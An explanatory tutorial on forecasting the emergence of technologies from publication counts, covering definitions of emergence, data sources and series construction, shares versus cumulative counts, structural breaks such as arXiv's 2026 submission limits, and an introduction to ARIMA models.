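# Forecasting the emergence of technologies from publication counts with ARIMA, exponential smoothing and neural networks

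## What is forecast, and why papers are counted

Technology forecasting means estimating how a technology will develop, usually to help someone decide whether to fund, regulate or build on it. In one branch of the field, an analyst counts the scientific papers published on a technology each month or year, fits a model to these publication counts, and extends the series into the future. If a small topic seems about to grow quickly, the analyst may conclude that a new technology is emerging.

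Publication counts alone don't support that conclusion. A model can predict how many papers will appear next year, but whether growth in papers amounts to emergence depends on the definition of emergence.

### What emergence means

Researchers have not settled on a definition of "emerging technology". In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) started from 501 social-science publications, arrived at 12 studies that define the term, and drew five attributes from them. None of the 12 studies includes all five, and publication counts capture some far better than others.

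| Attribute | Meaning | Studies that include it (of 12) | What a publication count can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | The technology works on a new principle, or serves a new use | 2 | Very little |
| Relatively fast growth | It grows faster than other technologies in its domain | 3 | Growth in research, once papers have accumulated |
| Coherence | It has become a recognisable field with its own community | 4 | Indirect signs only |
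| Prominent impact | It could change an industry, a profession or society | 9 | Nothing direct |
| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Its outcomes and uses remain open | 7 | Nothing direct |

Growth is the attribute that a count measures, yet only three of the 12 studies mention it. Counting also depends on coherence, since an analyst can count papers only under a name or category that researchers share. Novelty is harder to detect from a count. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves and later carried telegraphy, voice and data. Rotolo and colleagues observe that it was radically new in each domain it entered, although the technology itself was old. An analyst could not tell from a rising count of papers on wireless which of these shifts was under way.

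Other definitions fit the available data more closely. In *Exploring the fundamental conceptual units of technical emergence*, Suominen and Newman (2017) propose novelty, persistence, community and growth, which an analyst can track by following noun phrases through a database. They chose persistence over coherence partly because it is simpler to measure, and they concede that their approach cannot distinguish good ideas from bad ones. According to *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022), Wang (2018) kept most of the five attributes for research topics but replaced prominent impact with scientific impact.

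For work with publication counts, it is practical to define emergence more narrowly, as a new technology's passage from marginal activity to fast, sustained growth. Each study uses its own threshold for how fast the growth must be and how long it must last. Rotolo and colleagues place this passage between a "pre-emergence" period, when growth is slow or has not begun, and a "post-emergence" period, when growth steadies or declines. The whole course resembles an S-curve, which starts slowly, accelerates and levels off, though some technologies never leave the pre-emergence period.

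A topic's growth also has to be compared with the growth of science as a whole. Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023), in *What's next?*, studied topics in PubMed, the large database of biomedical literature. Medline, the index at its core, recorded 274,000 citable works in 1979 and 774,000 in 2021, so a topic that only kept pace would have grown 2.8-fold. The study therefore used each topic's share, which is its publication count divided by the number of all papers in the same source and period. Michon and Tummers (2009), in *The Dynamic Interest in Topics within the Biomedical Scientific Community*, compared topics with total output from 1957 to 2007. They found that some topics followed the total, some varied strongly, and some were new and grew explosively, which is the only one of the three patterns that looks like emergence.

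The breadth of the topic also matters. In Ofer and colleagues' data, the share of papers on RNA stayed roughly level for decades, but within that topic, CRISPR (a gene-editing method) and long noncoding RNA each grew tenfold within ten years.

### Why papers

Papers are convenient to count because they are public and dated, and databases hold decades of them, so another analyst can repeat the count. They also cover research that has no product, price or customer yet. Measures of performance, such as cost per unit, track technical progress more directly, but Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond S-curves* that such figures exist for only some technologies and that long records of them are hard to collect. Citations indicate which papers other researchers used, but Suominen and Newman say significant citation activity can take up to five years to appear, whereas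 a paper can be counted as soon as the database lists it.

Patents are the main alternative, and they have a clearer link to economic value. But Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, note that inventors leave many innovations unpatented, that patenting habits differ between industries, and that a policy change can set off a surge of filings. A database of granted patents also omits recent applications that are still pending, so the series is least reliable at its end, where a forecast begins.

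Mikova and Sokolova (2014) compared sources on green energy, including papers, patents, media, conferences, dissertations and presentations. Glavackij and colleagues report that in the later journal version of the study, papers and patents contributed the most trends.

Counting papers has drawbacks. Glavackij and colleagues note that the count depends on how a database assigns papers to technologies, and that it gives a minor paper the same weight as a seminal one. Järvenpää and colleagues add that companies publish only part of their research, and that a database's counts can rise simply because it has added journals.

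### Whether papers come before patents

A stronger claim for papers is that they give earlier warning. Glavackij and colleagues chose papers partly for this reason, citing a 2015 analysis by Segev, Jung and Choi in which trends appeared in papers four to five years before they appeared in patents, and nine years before they appeared in web searches and news articles.

Järvenpää and colleagues checked the order for three technologies by finding the first year in which each name appeared in a title or headline. For laser cladding, a way of coating metal surfaces, the first paper dates from 1980 and the first US patent from 1993. For the blue light-emitting diode (LED) the years are 1975 and 1988, and for biodiesel 1992 and 1995. Papers preceded patents every time, by three to 13 years. News was expected to come last, but did so only for laser cladding. News of blue LEDs began five years before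 the first patent, and news of biodiesel began in the same year as the first papers. Järvenpää and colleagues suggest that the expected sequence suits technologies that grow out of a scientific discovery, as laser cladding did. However, the first appearance of a name in a title is weak evidence. No one could have predicted growth from a single paper in 1975, and a patent can describe a blue LED without naming it in the title.

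The delay can also be measured from citations. Papers from projects funded by the European Research Council took an average of 3.7 years to be cited in a patent application, and some took ten years or more, according to Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023). Perrons, Jaffe and Le found in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* that the average lag for clean-energy patents had risen from about five to about eight years since the 1980s. These figures show how long research takes to reach the patents that draw on it, but not whether the number of papers or the number of patents on a technology starts rising rapidly first. Patents cite work that already exists, so the lag is positive either way.

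The PubMed study suggests the opposite. Across 125 topics, Ofer and colleagues correlated a topic's share of papers with the number of patents on it. The correlation was 0.37 for patents from the same year and 0.40 for patents from five years earlier (1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 none). Patents thus correlate slightly better with a topic's later popularity than with its current one. For CRISPR alone, the correlation was 0.93 with patents from the same year, 0.98 with patents from a year earlier and 0.88 with patents from a year later. Ofer and colleagues consider it plausible that inventors hold back papers because they have to keep an invention confidential until they file for a patent.

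Neither result is strong. The difference between 0.37 and 0.40 is small, and the CRISPR figures come from one technology whose papers and patents both rose steeply, which tends to push any correlation towards 1. The results also don't contradict the work that puts papers first. The earliest papers on a technology may well precede its patents, with most papers following once the patents show that the technology works. The evidence does not support a fixed lead time that an analyst could add to a paper trend to predict when patents will arrive.

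A topic's own history predicts its future much better than patents do. In the same data, a topic's share correlates at 0.95 with its share five years earlier, in large part because large topics tend to stay large. Forecasting emergence requires predicting change, which is harder. Ofer and colleagues found that a baseline using only the lagged value explained 97 percent of the variation in share, but only 0.4 percent of the variation in the percentage change in share over five years.

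### The vocabulary of a forecast

If 20 papers on a technology appeared in October, 24 in November and 30 in December, these counts, in order, form a time series. In a forecast for January, the earlier counts are called lags, with December's count the first lag and November's the second. A lasting rise or fall is a trend, and a pattern that repeats at the same time each year is seasonality. If a conference deadline brings a burst of papers each May, a model should predict another burst the following May rather than treat the increase as lasting growth.

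Suppose the analyst makes a forecast at the end of December. December is the forecast origin, the last period whose data the analyst may use, and a forecast for March has a horizon of three months. The simplest forecast is the naive forecast, which assumes that the latest value will repeat. If 30 papers appeared in December, the naive forecast is 30 for each of the next three months. Any model should be more accurate than the naive forecast. If 42 papers appear in March, the naive forecast is off by 12, and a model that predicted 38 is off by four.

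Waiting years to check each forecast is impractical, so researchers test their models on past data. They choose a past date as the origin and fit the model to the counts up to that point, the training data. They then compare its forecasts with the later counts they held back, the test data. Ofer and colleagues, for example, used an origin of 2017 and a horizon of five years, limiting their model to information from 2017 and checking its forecasts against PubMed data for 2022.

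### Three ways to use past values

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value in a series from a weighted sum of a few recent values and its own recent errors. If the series has a trend, the analyst usually replaces the counts with their changes from one period to the next before working out the weights.

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the current level of the series and, where needed, of its trend and seasonal pattern. Each new count corrects these estimates a little, and the influence of older counts shrinks by a constant factor with each time step.

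A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the function predicts counts well from the counts that came before them. The network can pick up relationships that a weighted sum would miss, but it generally needs many examples to do so.

Suominen and Newman trace the methods of technology forecasting to organisations such as the RAND Corporation after the Second World War, where much of the work relied on expert opinion. Rotolo and colleagues review later studies that used counts. In 1995, Porter and Detampel counted keywords in abstracts and fitted growth curves to the counts, and in 2003 Bengisu fitted straight lines to yearly numbers of papers. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), Tsai, Berleant and colleagues narrowed 5,498 search results to 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends of various kinds. They found that growth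 curves and time-series methods had stayed popular over the previous decade, while hybrids that use machine learning were recent. They thought more evidence was needed to show whether the hybrids were better.

Researchers have since applied neural networks to publication counts too. In *TrendyGenes, a computational pipeline for the detection of literature trends* (2021), Serrano Najera, Narganes Carlon and Crowther trained one on the literature about human genes from 1980 to 2013 and used it to predict publication counts for 2014 to 2019. The predictions were accurate for most genes but far too low for the few whose counts surged. A company looking for new drug targets would presumably most want to know about those surges. Glavackij and colleagues took a network design first used to forecast demand for products on Amazon and applied it to monthly uploads in 148 subject categories of arXiv,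 an online archive of research papers.

### Who uses the forecasts, and when they need them

Intelligence agencies have been important customers for these forecasts. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition). Zhang, Porter and colleagues (2019) write in *Forecasting technical emergence* that FUSE sparked interest in measuring emergence. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, used FUSE's performance benchmarks to judge three-year forecasts of growth in small research communities. Ofer and colleagues have civilian users in mind, namely funding agencies, and universities that must decide whom to hire and what to teach. *Predictive analysis of multiple future scientific impacts by embedding a heterogeneous network* gives the European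 Parliament's technology assessment units as an example of public bodies that do this kind of foresight.

Most of these users want the forecast while a technology is young and a decision can still make a difference, which is also when the series of counts is shortest. Glavackij and colleagues make this criticism of S-curves, but it applies to any model fitted only to one technology's past. Three years of history yield three yearly counts or 36 monthly ones. Monthly counts provide more data, but they are noisy when numbers are small. At four papers a month, one extra paper is a rise of 25 percent. In *Forecasting Emerging Trends from Scientific Literature*, Asooja, Bordea and colleagues wanted to predict keywords in the proceedings of LREC, a conference on language resources. They had so few data points that they used regression instead of standard time-series methods.

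Forecasts are less accurate when they are made from less of a series. When Glavackij and colleagues fitted ARIMA to the first third of a series and forecast the next three years, the median error was 51.5 percent. With the first two-thirds, it fell to 26.7 percent. Their categories are whole fields, such as mathematical physics, and a single new technology could easily be harder to predict. Ofer and colleagues included a topic in their data only after it had appeared in at least four of the past five years, which is a sensible guard against indexing errors but also leaves out a technology's first years. According to Rotolo and colleagues, the growth of technologies that are emerging now has yet to appear in papers or patents, and an analyst who wants an early sign of it may have to look at funding instead.

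## From papers to a series that a model can use

A forecasting model needs a series of numbers. To build one from papers, the analyst chooses a database, decides which of its papers concern the technology, removes duplicates and sets the length of each period. Any of these decisions can change the counts. For example, two reasonable definitions of a paper on language models give totals of 1,296 and 3,720 for the same five conferences in 2025.

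### Choosing a source

Analysts usually take their counts from one of five sources. On arXiv, authors post preprints without waiting for peer review, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. PubMed covers biomedicine. Scopus and Web of Science are subscription databases that index selected journals and conference proceedings in most fields. OpenAlex is a free catalogue of research in all fields, compiled largely by software.

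For large, well-indexed bodies of work, the choice of database may matter little. In *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026), which looked at papers in leading journals, the OpenAlex total for computer science was 2.4 percent below the Scopus total, and the two counts agreed to within 10 percent for 74 percent of the 90 institutions. Counts for narrow topics can differ more. *Bibliometric analysis of neurite orientation dispersion and density imaging*, which covers a brain-imaging method, found 679 papers in Web of Science and 844 in Scopus, or 24 percent more. Both series grew steadily, so either could support a forecast, but switching from one to the other partway through would add a jump caused only by the change of database.

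A database can also distort the pattern of growth. In OpenAlex, China's output rose quickly until 2011, when it was close to that of the United States, and then fluctuated until 2016. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) compared these figures with Web of Science and Scopus, where China's output grew steadily. A model fitted to the OpenAlex series would have learned fluctuations that came from the database. Running the same query in a second database is an easy way to catch such errors.

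### Deciding which papers belong

The simplest way to assign papers to a technology is to use an existing category. On arXiv, authors choose a subject category when they upload a paper, and moderators check the choice. Glavackij and colleagues treated each of these categories as a technology, so they didn't need to search for papers. However, they acknowledge that a large category such as machine learning contains many topics, and that adding them together can hide how each one develops. If the number of papers on one method doubles while the number on another halves, the category's total may barely change.

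A search string is more specific. The analyst lists words or phrases and counts the papers that contain them in the title, abstract or keywords. A string that is too loose picks up unrelated work. For example, "diffusion model" can mean a technique for generating images, a model of how molecules spread, or a model of how people make quick decisions. But if the string is too strict, it misses papers that use other words. PubMed automatically adds related terms and acronyms to a query, so an analyst should check what the database searched for.

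Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, reduced the problem of unrelated papers by collecting only papers accepted at five leading AI conferences. ACL covers language processing, CVPR covers computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general. Software extracted key phrases from each paper, and the researchers then mapped the phrases to a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of labels that combines different forms of a name, such as "LLM" and "large language models", into a single concept.

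Even with a controlled vocabulary, the analyst has to decide how wide a topic is. The label "large language models" applied to about 1,296 papers in 2025, whereas 3,720 papers had a key phrase containing "language model". For reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, the label alone covers about 595 papers, or about 1,202 with its subtopics. Comparing a narrow count with a broad one can reverse a ranking. Khanbayov and Kurban count about 2,101 papers on diffusion models in 2025 across all related labels. Diffusion models appear to be the larger topic if that figure is compared with 1,296, but language models lead by 3,720 to 2,101 when both counts are broad.

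When no list of topics exists, a topic model can produce one. A common kind treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together, and estimates both from the text. For *Forecasting Technological Directions in Wireless Networks and Mobile Computing via AutoML Framework*, Abolfadl, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus by keyword and kept 127,820 abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They sorted the abstracts into 15 clusters of similar papers, ran topic models within each cluster, and had a language model name the topics. They then merged the 170 resulting labels, some as narrow as "RFID Anti-Collision Protocol", into 49.

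Merging labels makes the series less noisy. If every abstract had one label, 170 labels would average about four papers a month each, and 49 labels about 14. But merged labels are more likely to hide a new technology inside an older one. Fitting a topic model to the whole period is also a problem, because the latest papers help define its topics, and a forecaster in 2015 would not have had those topics to count.

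Topic models can also divide a paper between topics. *Unveiling temporal and spatial research trends in precision agriculture* calculates a topic's share for a year by averaging its proportions in that year's papers. If a topic makes up 60 percent of one paper, 30 percent of another and none of a third, its share is 30 percent, whereas a search string would count two of the three papers.

The analyst can test any selection method by reading a random sample of the papers it selected and another of those it left out. The samples should come from several years. A method that misses a fifth of the papers every year lowers the level of the series but not its growth rate, but one that misses half of the early papers and few of the later ones makes the series grow faster than the literature did.

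### Names that change

That second kind of error is a particular risk with young technologies, whose names have not settled. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could identify the early research directions behind 25 topics that had become established by 2024. They followed each direction over six years and found that matching words was unreliable because researchers often rename or rephrase a direction as it matures. For 2019 to 2023, they counted papers whose abstracts matched the direction. For 2024, they counted papers that cited at least one of the early papers, regardless of wording.

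Selecting papers by their citations solves the naming problem, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing as matching search words. A paper can cite early work in passing, and papers that match the words may cite none of it. Changing the rule in the final year may be acceptable for checking whether a topic rose at all, but in a series meant for forecasting it could create a jump where the forecast begins. It would be safer to apply one rule to every year, or to calculate both counts for a few years and see how far they differ.

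The conference data contain a likely case of renaming. At ACL, the label "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021, and Khanbayov and Kurban say the broader label for large language models then absorbed it. Some of the later rise in "large language models" may therefore be the same kind of work under a new name. Renaming can't explain most of the rise, though, because papers with the phrase "language model", which covers both names, also rose from fewer than 340 a year up to 2022 to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

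### Duplicates, dates and periods

The same work can appear as a preprint in October, at a conference the next spring and in a journal a year later. An analyst who combines databases will count it two or three times unless they match the versions. Identifiers often differ between versions, so matching usually relies on titles and authors as well. The earliest date is a sensible choice for early warning, provided the analyst uses it for every paper.

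Dates can differ even when two databases list the same version. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared 5,936,235 articles and reviews in Web of Science and OpenAlex and found different publication years for 470,107 of them, almost 8 percent. A common reason is that a journal puts a paper online in December and assigns it to an issue the following year. The total over several years stays the same, but papers move from one year to the next, which can turn steady growth into a dip followed by a surge.

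The analyst then groups the papers by period. Glavackij and colleagues chose months because yearly counts gave them too few values and daily counts were very noisy. A monthly series shows short-term movements in more detail than a yearly one, but it covers the same years of long-term growth, so it adds less information than its length suggests. Papers from a conference that meets once a year can only form a yearly series.

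Monthly counts vary with the season because of conference deadlines, holidays and differences in the number of working days. The easiest remedy is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier. Another is to divide each count by that month's usual ratio to the average month. If May usually has 1.2 times as many papers as the average month and this May had 60, the adjusted count is 60 / 1.2 = 50. Estimating these ratios takes several full years of data, which a new technology may not have. Adding up the past 12 months also removes the seasonal pattern, but a sudden rise then takes up to a year to show in full.

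### Recent papers and very small counts

The latest values in a series are usually too low, because databases take time to add papers. An analyst who downloads the data in January may get only part of December's papers, and a model fitted to the incomplete counts will extend a slowdown that never took place. If the analyst drops the incomplete months, the forecast has to reach further ahead. The analyst can instead estimate their final counts. Suppose a database typically lists 80 percent of a month's eventual total three months after the month ends. If it lists 160 papers at that point, a reasonable estimate of the final count is 160 / 0.8 = 200.

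Calculating that percentage requires dated copies of earlier downloads. The copies are also useful for testing a model on past data, because today's count for 2022 includes papers the database added later. A test that uses today's count gives the model more complete data than a forecaster had at the time.

Preprints avoid much, but not all, of this delay. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that moderators' workload can hold papers back for days or weeks. If an analyst dates papers by when they appear, some will be counted in the month after they were submitted.

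Very small counts make the early part of the series noisy. If papers appear independently at a constant average rate, the count in each period follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With an average of 4 papers a month, the count typically varies by about 2, or half the average. With an average of 100, it varies by about 10, or a tenth of the average. The monthly count for a young technology can therefore double or fall sharply even when the underlying publication rate hasn't changed.

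Growth rates are especially unstable when counts are this low. In the conference data, papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering, numbered 1 in 2023, 22 in 2024 and 97 in 2025. One more paper in 2023 would have halved the 2024 increase from 22-fold to 11-fold.

Percentage growth from a count of zero is undefined. An analyst also needs to know whether a zero means that there were no papers on the topic, that its name had not yet been coined or that data are missing. Starting a series only once the topic appears regularly, as Ofer and colleagues did, avoids most early zeros. For new methods, Zhou and colleagues required a topic to keep at least 80 percent of its frequency from one year to the next, but waived this rule when the earlier year had at most one paper.

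### Counts, shares and cumulative counts

The same papers can give a raw count for each period, a share of all papers, or a cumulative count of papers so far. The number of papers on diffusion models at the five AI conferences was close to zero before 2021. The figures from 2022 are as follows.

| Year | All papers | Diffusion-model papers | Share | Cumulative count since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
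| 2022 | 8,733 | 128 | 1.5% | 128 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 757 | 6.2% | 885 |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 1,696 | 11.8% | 2,581 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 2,101 | 10.6% | 4,682 |

In 2025 the number of diffusion-model papers rose by 24 percent, but their share fell because the conferences accepted 37.5 percent more papers than the year before. Keeping the 2024 share would have required about 2,332 diffusion-model papers, 231 more than there were. Raw counts therefore show continued growth, while shares show a peak. Both results are correct, but only the shares account for the growth of the conferences.

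However, a topic's share can fall even if just as many researchers work on it, because shares depend on what else is growing. Papers with the phrase "language model", for example, went from 7.8 percent of the total in 2023 to 18.8 percent in 2025, which can lower the shares of other topics. Using shares also doesn't remove every upward trend. Ofer and colleagues found that the average share of their 125 PubMed topics still rose over time, probably in part because they had chosen some topics from a list of emerging technologies.

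The trend also depends on which total the counts are divided by. Varghese, Bickmann and colleagues (2025), in *Publication Counts in Context*, propose dividing the number of results for a query by the number for a reference term. A broad reference term gives something close to an ordinary share, while a narrower one lets the analyst compare a method with the field that uses it. If papers on a method rise from 100 to 300 while papers in its field rise from 1,000 to 2,000, the method's count triples but grows only 1.5-fold relative to the field.

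Cumulative counts are the easiest to misread. They can only rise or stay level, so they hide a decline in yearly publications. At CVPR, papers on neural radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 in 2023 and then declined, but their cumulative count would have kept growing. Cumulative counts also make almost any model look accurate, because each value includes all the earlier ones.

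The problem appears in the brain-imaging study, *Bibliometric analysis of neurite orientation dispersion and density imaging*, which fitted a cubic curve to the cumulative count from 2012 to 2025 and reported an R² of 0.9987. R² is the fraction of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The study cited this fit as support for the curve's "predictive validity" and projected about 1,358 papers by 2030, which would mean as many papers in the five years after 2025 as in the previous 14. *Four decades of tinnitus pathology research* fitted a quadratic curve to yearly counts instead and reported an R² of only 0.84, while *Inflammatory and immune pathways in Ménière’s disease* fitted cubic curves to yearly counts and reported values above 0.90.

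These studies cover different topics, so they don't isolate the effect of adding up the counts, but an invented series can show it. Suppose that 60, 140, 80, 120, 70 and 130 papers appear in six successive years. A straight line fitted to these counts has an R² of 0.08, so it explains almost none of the variation. A straight line fitted to the cumulative counts (60, 200, 280, 400, 470 and 600) has an R² of 0.99, yet it is no better at predicting how many papers will appear the following year.

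Cumulative counts also make forecast errors look smaller. At the end of 2024, a naive forecast for the five conferences would have been 14,399 papers in 2025. The actual number was 19,800, so the forecast was 5,401 papers too low, an error of 27 percent. As a cumulative count, the forecast would have been 75,413 against an actual 80,814, which is still 5,401 papers too low but an error of only 6.7 percent. Cumulative counts can be useful for estimating the ceiling of an S-curve. To judge a forecast made with them, an analyst should convert it back into papers per period and test it on later data, since even a genuine R² only describes how well a curve fits the past.

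### Structural breaks and arXiv's new limit

Forecasts from past counts assume that the series will go on behaving as it has, so a structural break, which is a lasting change in that behaviour, can make them wrong. *Forecasting the future of library and information science and its sub-fields* shows how large the error can be over a long horizon. Had the growth up to 1950 continued, the field would have produced 30 percent of the papers it had by the time of the study. Growth up to 1970 gives 61 percent, and growth up to 2000 gives 94 percent. The last figure is the closest partly because that forecast covers the shortest period.

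arXiv offers a current example. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the archive's announcement of a new limit on submissions. Because all three figures are for September, seasonality doesn't affect the comparison. Over the first eight years, submissions grew by an average of 9.6 percent a year. Over the next two they grew by 40 percent a year. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from September 2024 would have expected about 24,700 submissions two years later, and the actual number was 63 percent higher.

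On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris describes the limits as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what practice should be for authors who use AI. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4 percent more than in September. The average monthly increase over the previous two years was about 2.8 percent, so the first month shows no sign of a slowdown. But one month is very little evidence, because September and October may normally differ and no one knows how many papers would have arrived without the limits.

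The limit may affect when papers arrive and who submits them more than how many there are. A researcher with four finished papers can submit two in October and two in November. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the rule applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, and expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. But rejected papers also count towards the limit (Avasthi, 2026), which may discourage people from submitting weak ones. That could change the number of submissions without much effect on the number of papers that arXiv posts, so an analyst must be clear about whether the series counts submissions or posted papers.

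This was the latest of several rule changes within a year. Singh (2025) reports that on 31 October 2025 arXiv began requiring proof of peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science. Gault adds that in January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and that in May it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit low-quality AI-generated papers. Anyone who models monthly computer-science submissions across this period needs to allow for all these changes.

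When a break affects only certain papers, the analyst may be able to apply one rule to the whole series. For example, leaving out review articles and position papers in every year would make computer science on arXiv more comparable before and after October 2025. Zhou and colleagues exclude surveys because one survey mentions many topics and inflates the count for each. Where the counts can't be made comparable, the analyst can discard the data from before the break, though this shortens the series. The analyst can also add a variable to the model that equals 0 before the break and 1 afterwards, so that the model estimates the size of the step. With only one or two months of data after October 2026, that estimate would be very unreliable.

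### What a paper measures when AI helps write it

Using publication counts to measure research effort assumes that a paper takes roughly the same effort from year to year. If the same effort produces twice as many papers, the count doubles. Boboris writes that, before AI, there was a practical limit to how quickly someone could produce independent papers, and that open repositories now see a sharp increase in submissions per author. This increase is direct evidence that the effort per paper has changed.

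Part of the increase may reflect more research. According to Gault, researchers use language models to analyse large data sets, write code and design parts of experiments, as well as to write papers. If AI lets a group complete two real studies in the time it once needed for one, the count still measures results but overstates the growth in effort. arXiv reports more "thin papers of narrow scope", more studies split into several papers, and more dense papers written by AI. These can raise the count with little or no additional research. The monthly totals don't separate these sources of growth.

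Using shares helps only if AI inflates paper counts equally in every topic. If every topic's count doubles, the total doubles too, and each topic's share stays the same. But growth has been very uneven. Avasthi says submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the two years in which total submissions doubled, so its share roughly tripled. The share would rise whether more people were doing AI research or AI researchers had been quicker than others to write papers with AI. A reference topic whose authors use the same tools would be a better comparison, if the analyst can find one.

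Another option is to count the distinct authors or research groups active in a topic, since one person's extra papers don't increase that number. But AI may also raise it by making it easier for people to publish briefly in a new field. Counts of accepted conference papers leave out work that reviewers rejected, but they also depend on how many papers a conference decides to accept. Avasthi similarly criticizes arXiv's limit, arguing that moderators' capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month. This is a problem for forecasters whether or not the limit is wise, because a count that follows the capacity of moderators or reviewers may miss a change in research. Growth in papers since 2024 is therefore weaker evidence of growing effort than the same growth would have been ten years earlier.

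### The running example

The worked examples below use the total number of papers accepted at the five AI conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban compiled these counts for their study of early warning signs, and removed duplicate entries and papers that had neither keywords nor an abstract. The series is short enough to check by hand.

| Year | Accepted papers | Change from previous year | Natural logarithm |
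|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,445 | – | 7.802 |
| 2018 | 3,614 | +47.8% | 8.193 |
| 2019 | 5,438 | +50.5% | 8.601 |
| 2020 | 6,389 | +17.5% | 8.762 |
| 2021 | 7,875 | +23.3% | 8.971 |
| 2022 | 8,733 | +10.9% | 9.075 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | +38.8% | 9.403 |
| 2024 | 14,399 | +18.8% | 9.575 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | +37.5% | 9.893 |

The series measures the whole field of AI, which was already large in 2017 and includes work on language models, computer vision, reinforcement learning and much else. A good forecast of the total would not show which technology within the field is emerging.

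Since 2019, growth has been higher in odd years than in even ones, largely because of ACL. Its yearly counts from 2019 to 2025 were 1,448, 1,263, 1,849, 1,651, 3,113, 2,755 and 4,547. In the last three years, the total grew by 39, 19 and 38 percent with ACL and by a much steadier 27, 29 and 31 percent without it. Before relying on this alternation, an analyst should find out whether it comes from the conference itself or from the way its papers were collected, because nine yearly values are too few to settle the question with a model.

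Forecasters often take the logarithm of a growing series before fitting a model. Suppose that a count starts at y₀ and grows by a constant fraction g each year. After t years it is

yₜ = y₀(1 + g)ᵗ

and its natural logarithm is

ln yₜ = ln y₀ + t ln(1 + g).

The first equation describes a curve that gets steeper every year, while the second describes a straight line, because the logarithm rises by the same amount, ln(1 + g), each year. For the conference series, the logarithm rose by 2.092 over eight years, or 0.261 a year. Since e^0.261 ≈ 1.299, average growth was about 29.9 percent a year. The actual values lie near the straight line that joins the first and last values, but the total was 13 percent above it in 2021 and 3 percent below it in 2022.

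Logarithms make a change in growth easier to see. For diffusion models, the logarithm of the count rose by 1.78 in 2023, by 0.81 in 2024 and by 0.21 in 2025. The raw count reached a new high every year, but its percentage growth slowed sharply. Logarithms also make errors comparable between small and large counts, because a forecast that is 10 percent too high is off by the same amount on the log scale whether the true count is 100 papers or 10,000.

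Zero has no logarithm, so a common solution is to add 1 to every count before taking logarithms. This makes almost no difference to a count of 10,000, but it does affect small counts. A rise from 1 paper to 2 becomes a rise from 2 to 3, so growth of 100 percent appears as 50 percent. The adjustment therefore understates growth in a technology's early years, which matter most for spotting emergence.

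A forecast made in logarithms also has to be converted back into papers. If the errors on the log scale are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, exponentiating the forecast gives the median, which the actual count is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is higher by a factor of e^(σ²/2), or 4.6 percent when σ = 0.3. More important, a straight line on the log scale is exponential growth on the original one. Extending the conference series at 29.9 percent a year gives about 73,000 accepted papers in 2030, almost four times the 2025 total. Using logarithms provides no reason to think that this growth will continue.

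## ARIMA models

Extending the conference series at its average growth rate uses only the first and last counts and the time between them. An autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model, named for its three components, can also use the order in which the counts rose and fell. If one year of fast growth tends to follow another, or a normal month tends to follow an unusually high one, the model estimates how strong that tendency is and uses it in the forecast.

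### The components

Autoregression predicts a value from earlier values of the same series. With one lag, the equation is

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where yₜ is the count in period t, c is a constant, φ is the weight on the previous count, and εₜ is the error, the part of the count that the model did not predict. If c = 20 and φ = 0.8, a month with 120 papers leads to a forecast of 20 + 0.8 × 120 = 116 for the next month. An analyst can estimate c and φ by ordinary regression, with each count as the outcome and the count before it as the predictor.

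This works for a stationary series, where one average level and one set of weights describe every period. Counts for a growing technology have no such level, so the analyst differences them, replacing each count with its change from the previous period. The conference counts of 2,445, 3,614 and 5,438 become changes of 1,169 and 1,824. Differencing again gives 655, the difference between those changes. "Integrated" refers to the reverse step of adding the forecast changes back onto the last count. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, points out that differencing removes trends but no other kind of non-stationarity.

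The moving-average component uses earlier forecast errors. Despite its name, it does not average the counts. With one lagged error, the equation is

yₜ = c + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

where θ is the weight on the previous error. Suppose a special issue brings 20 more papers than the model predicted. If θ = 0.5, the model adds 10 papers to the next month's forecast and nothing to later ones. An autoregressive model with φ = 0.5 would add 10, then 5, then 2.5, so the surprise would fade more slowly. Moving-average weights are harder to estimate, because no one observes the errors directly and each one depends on the errors before it. Software therefore uses maximum likelihood, a search for the coefficients that make the observed counts most probable.

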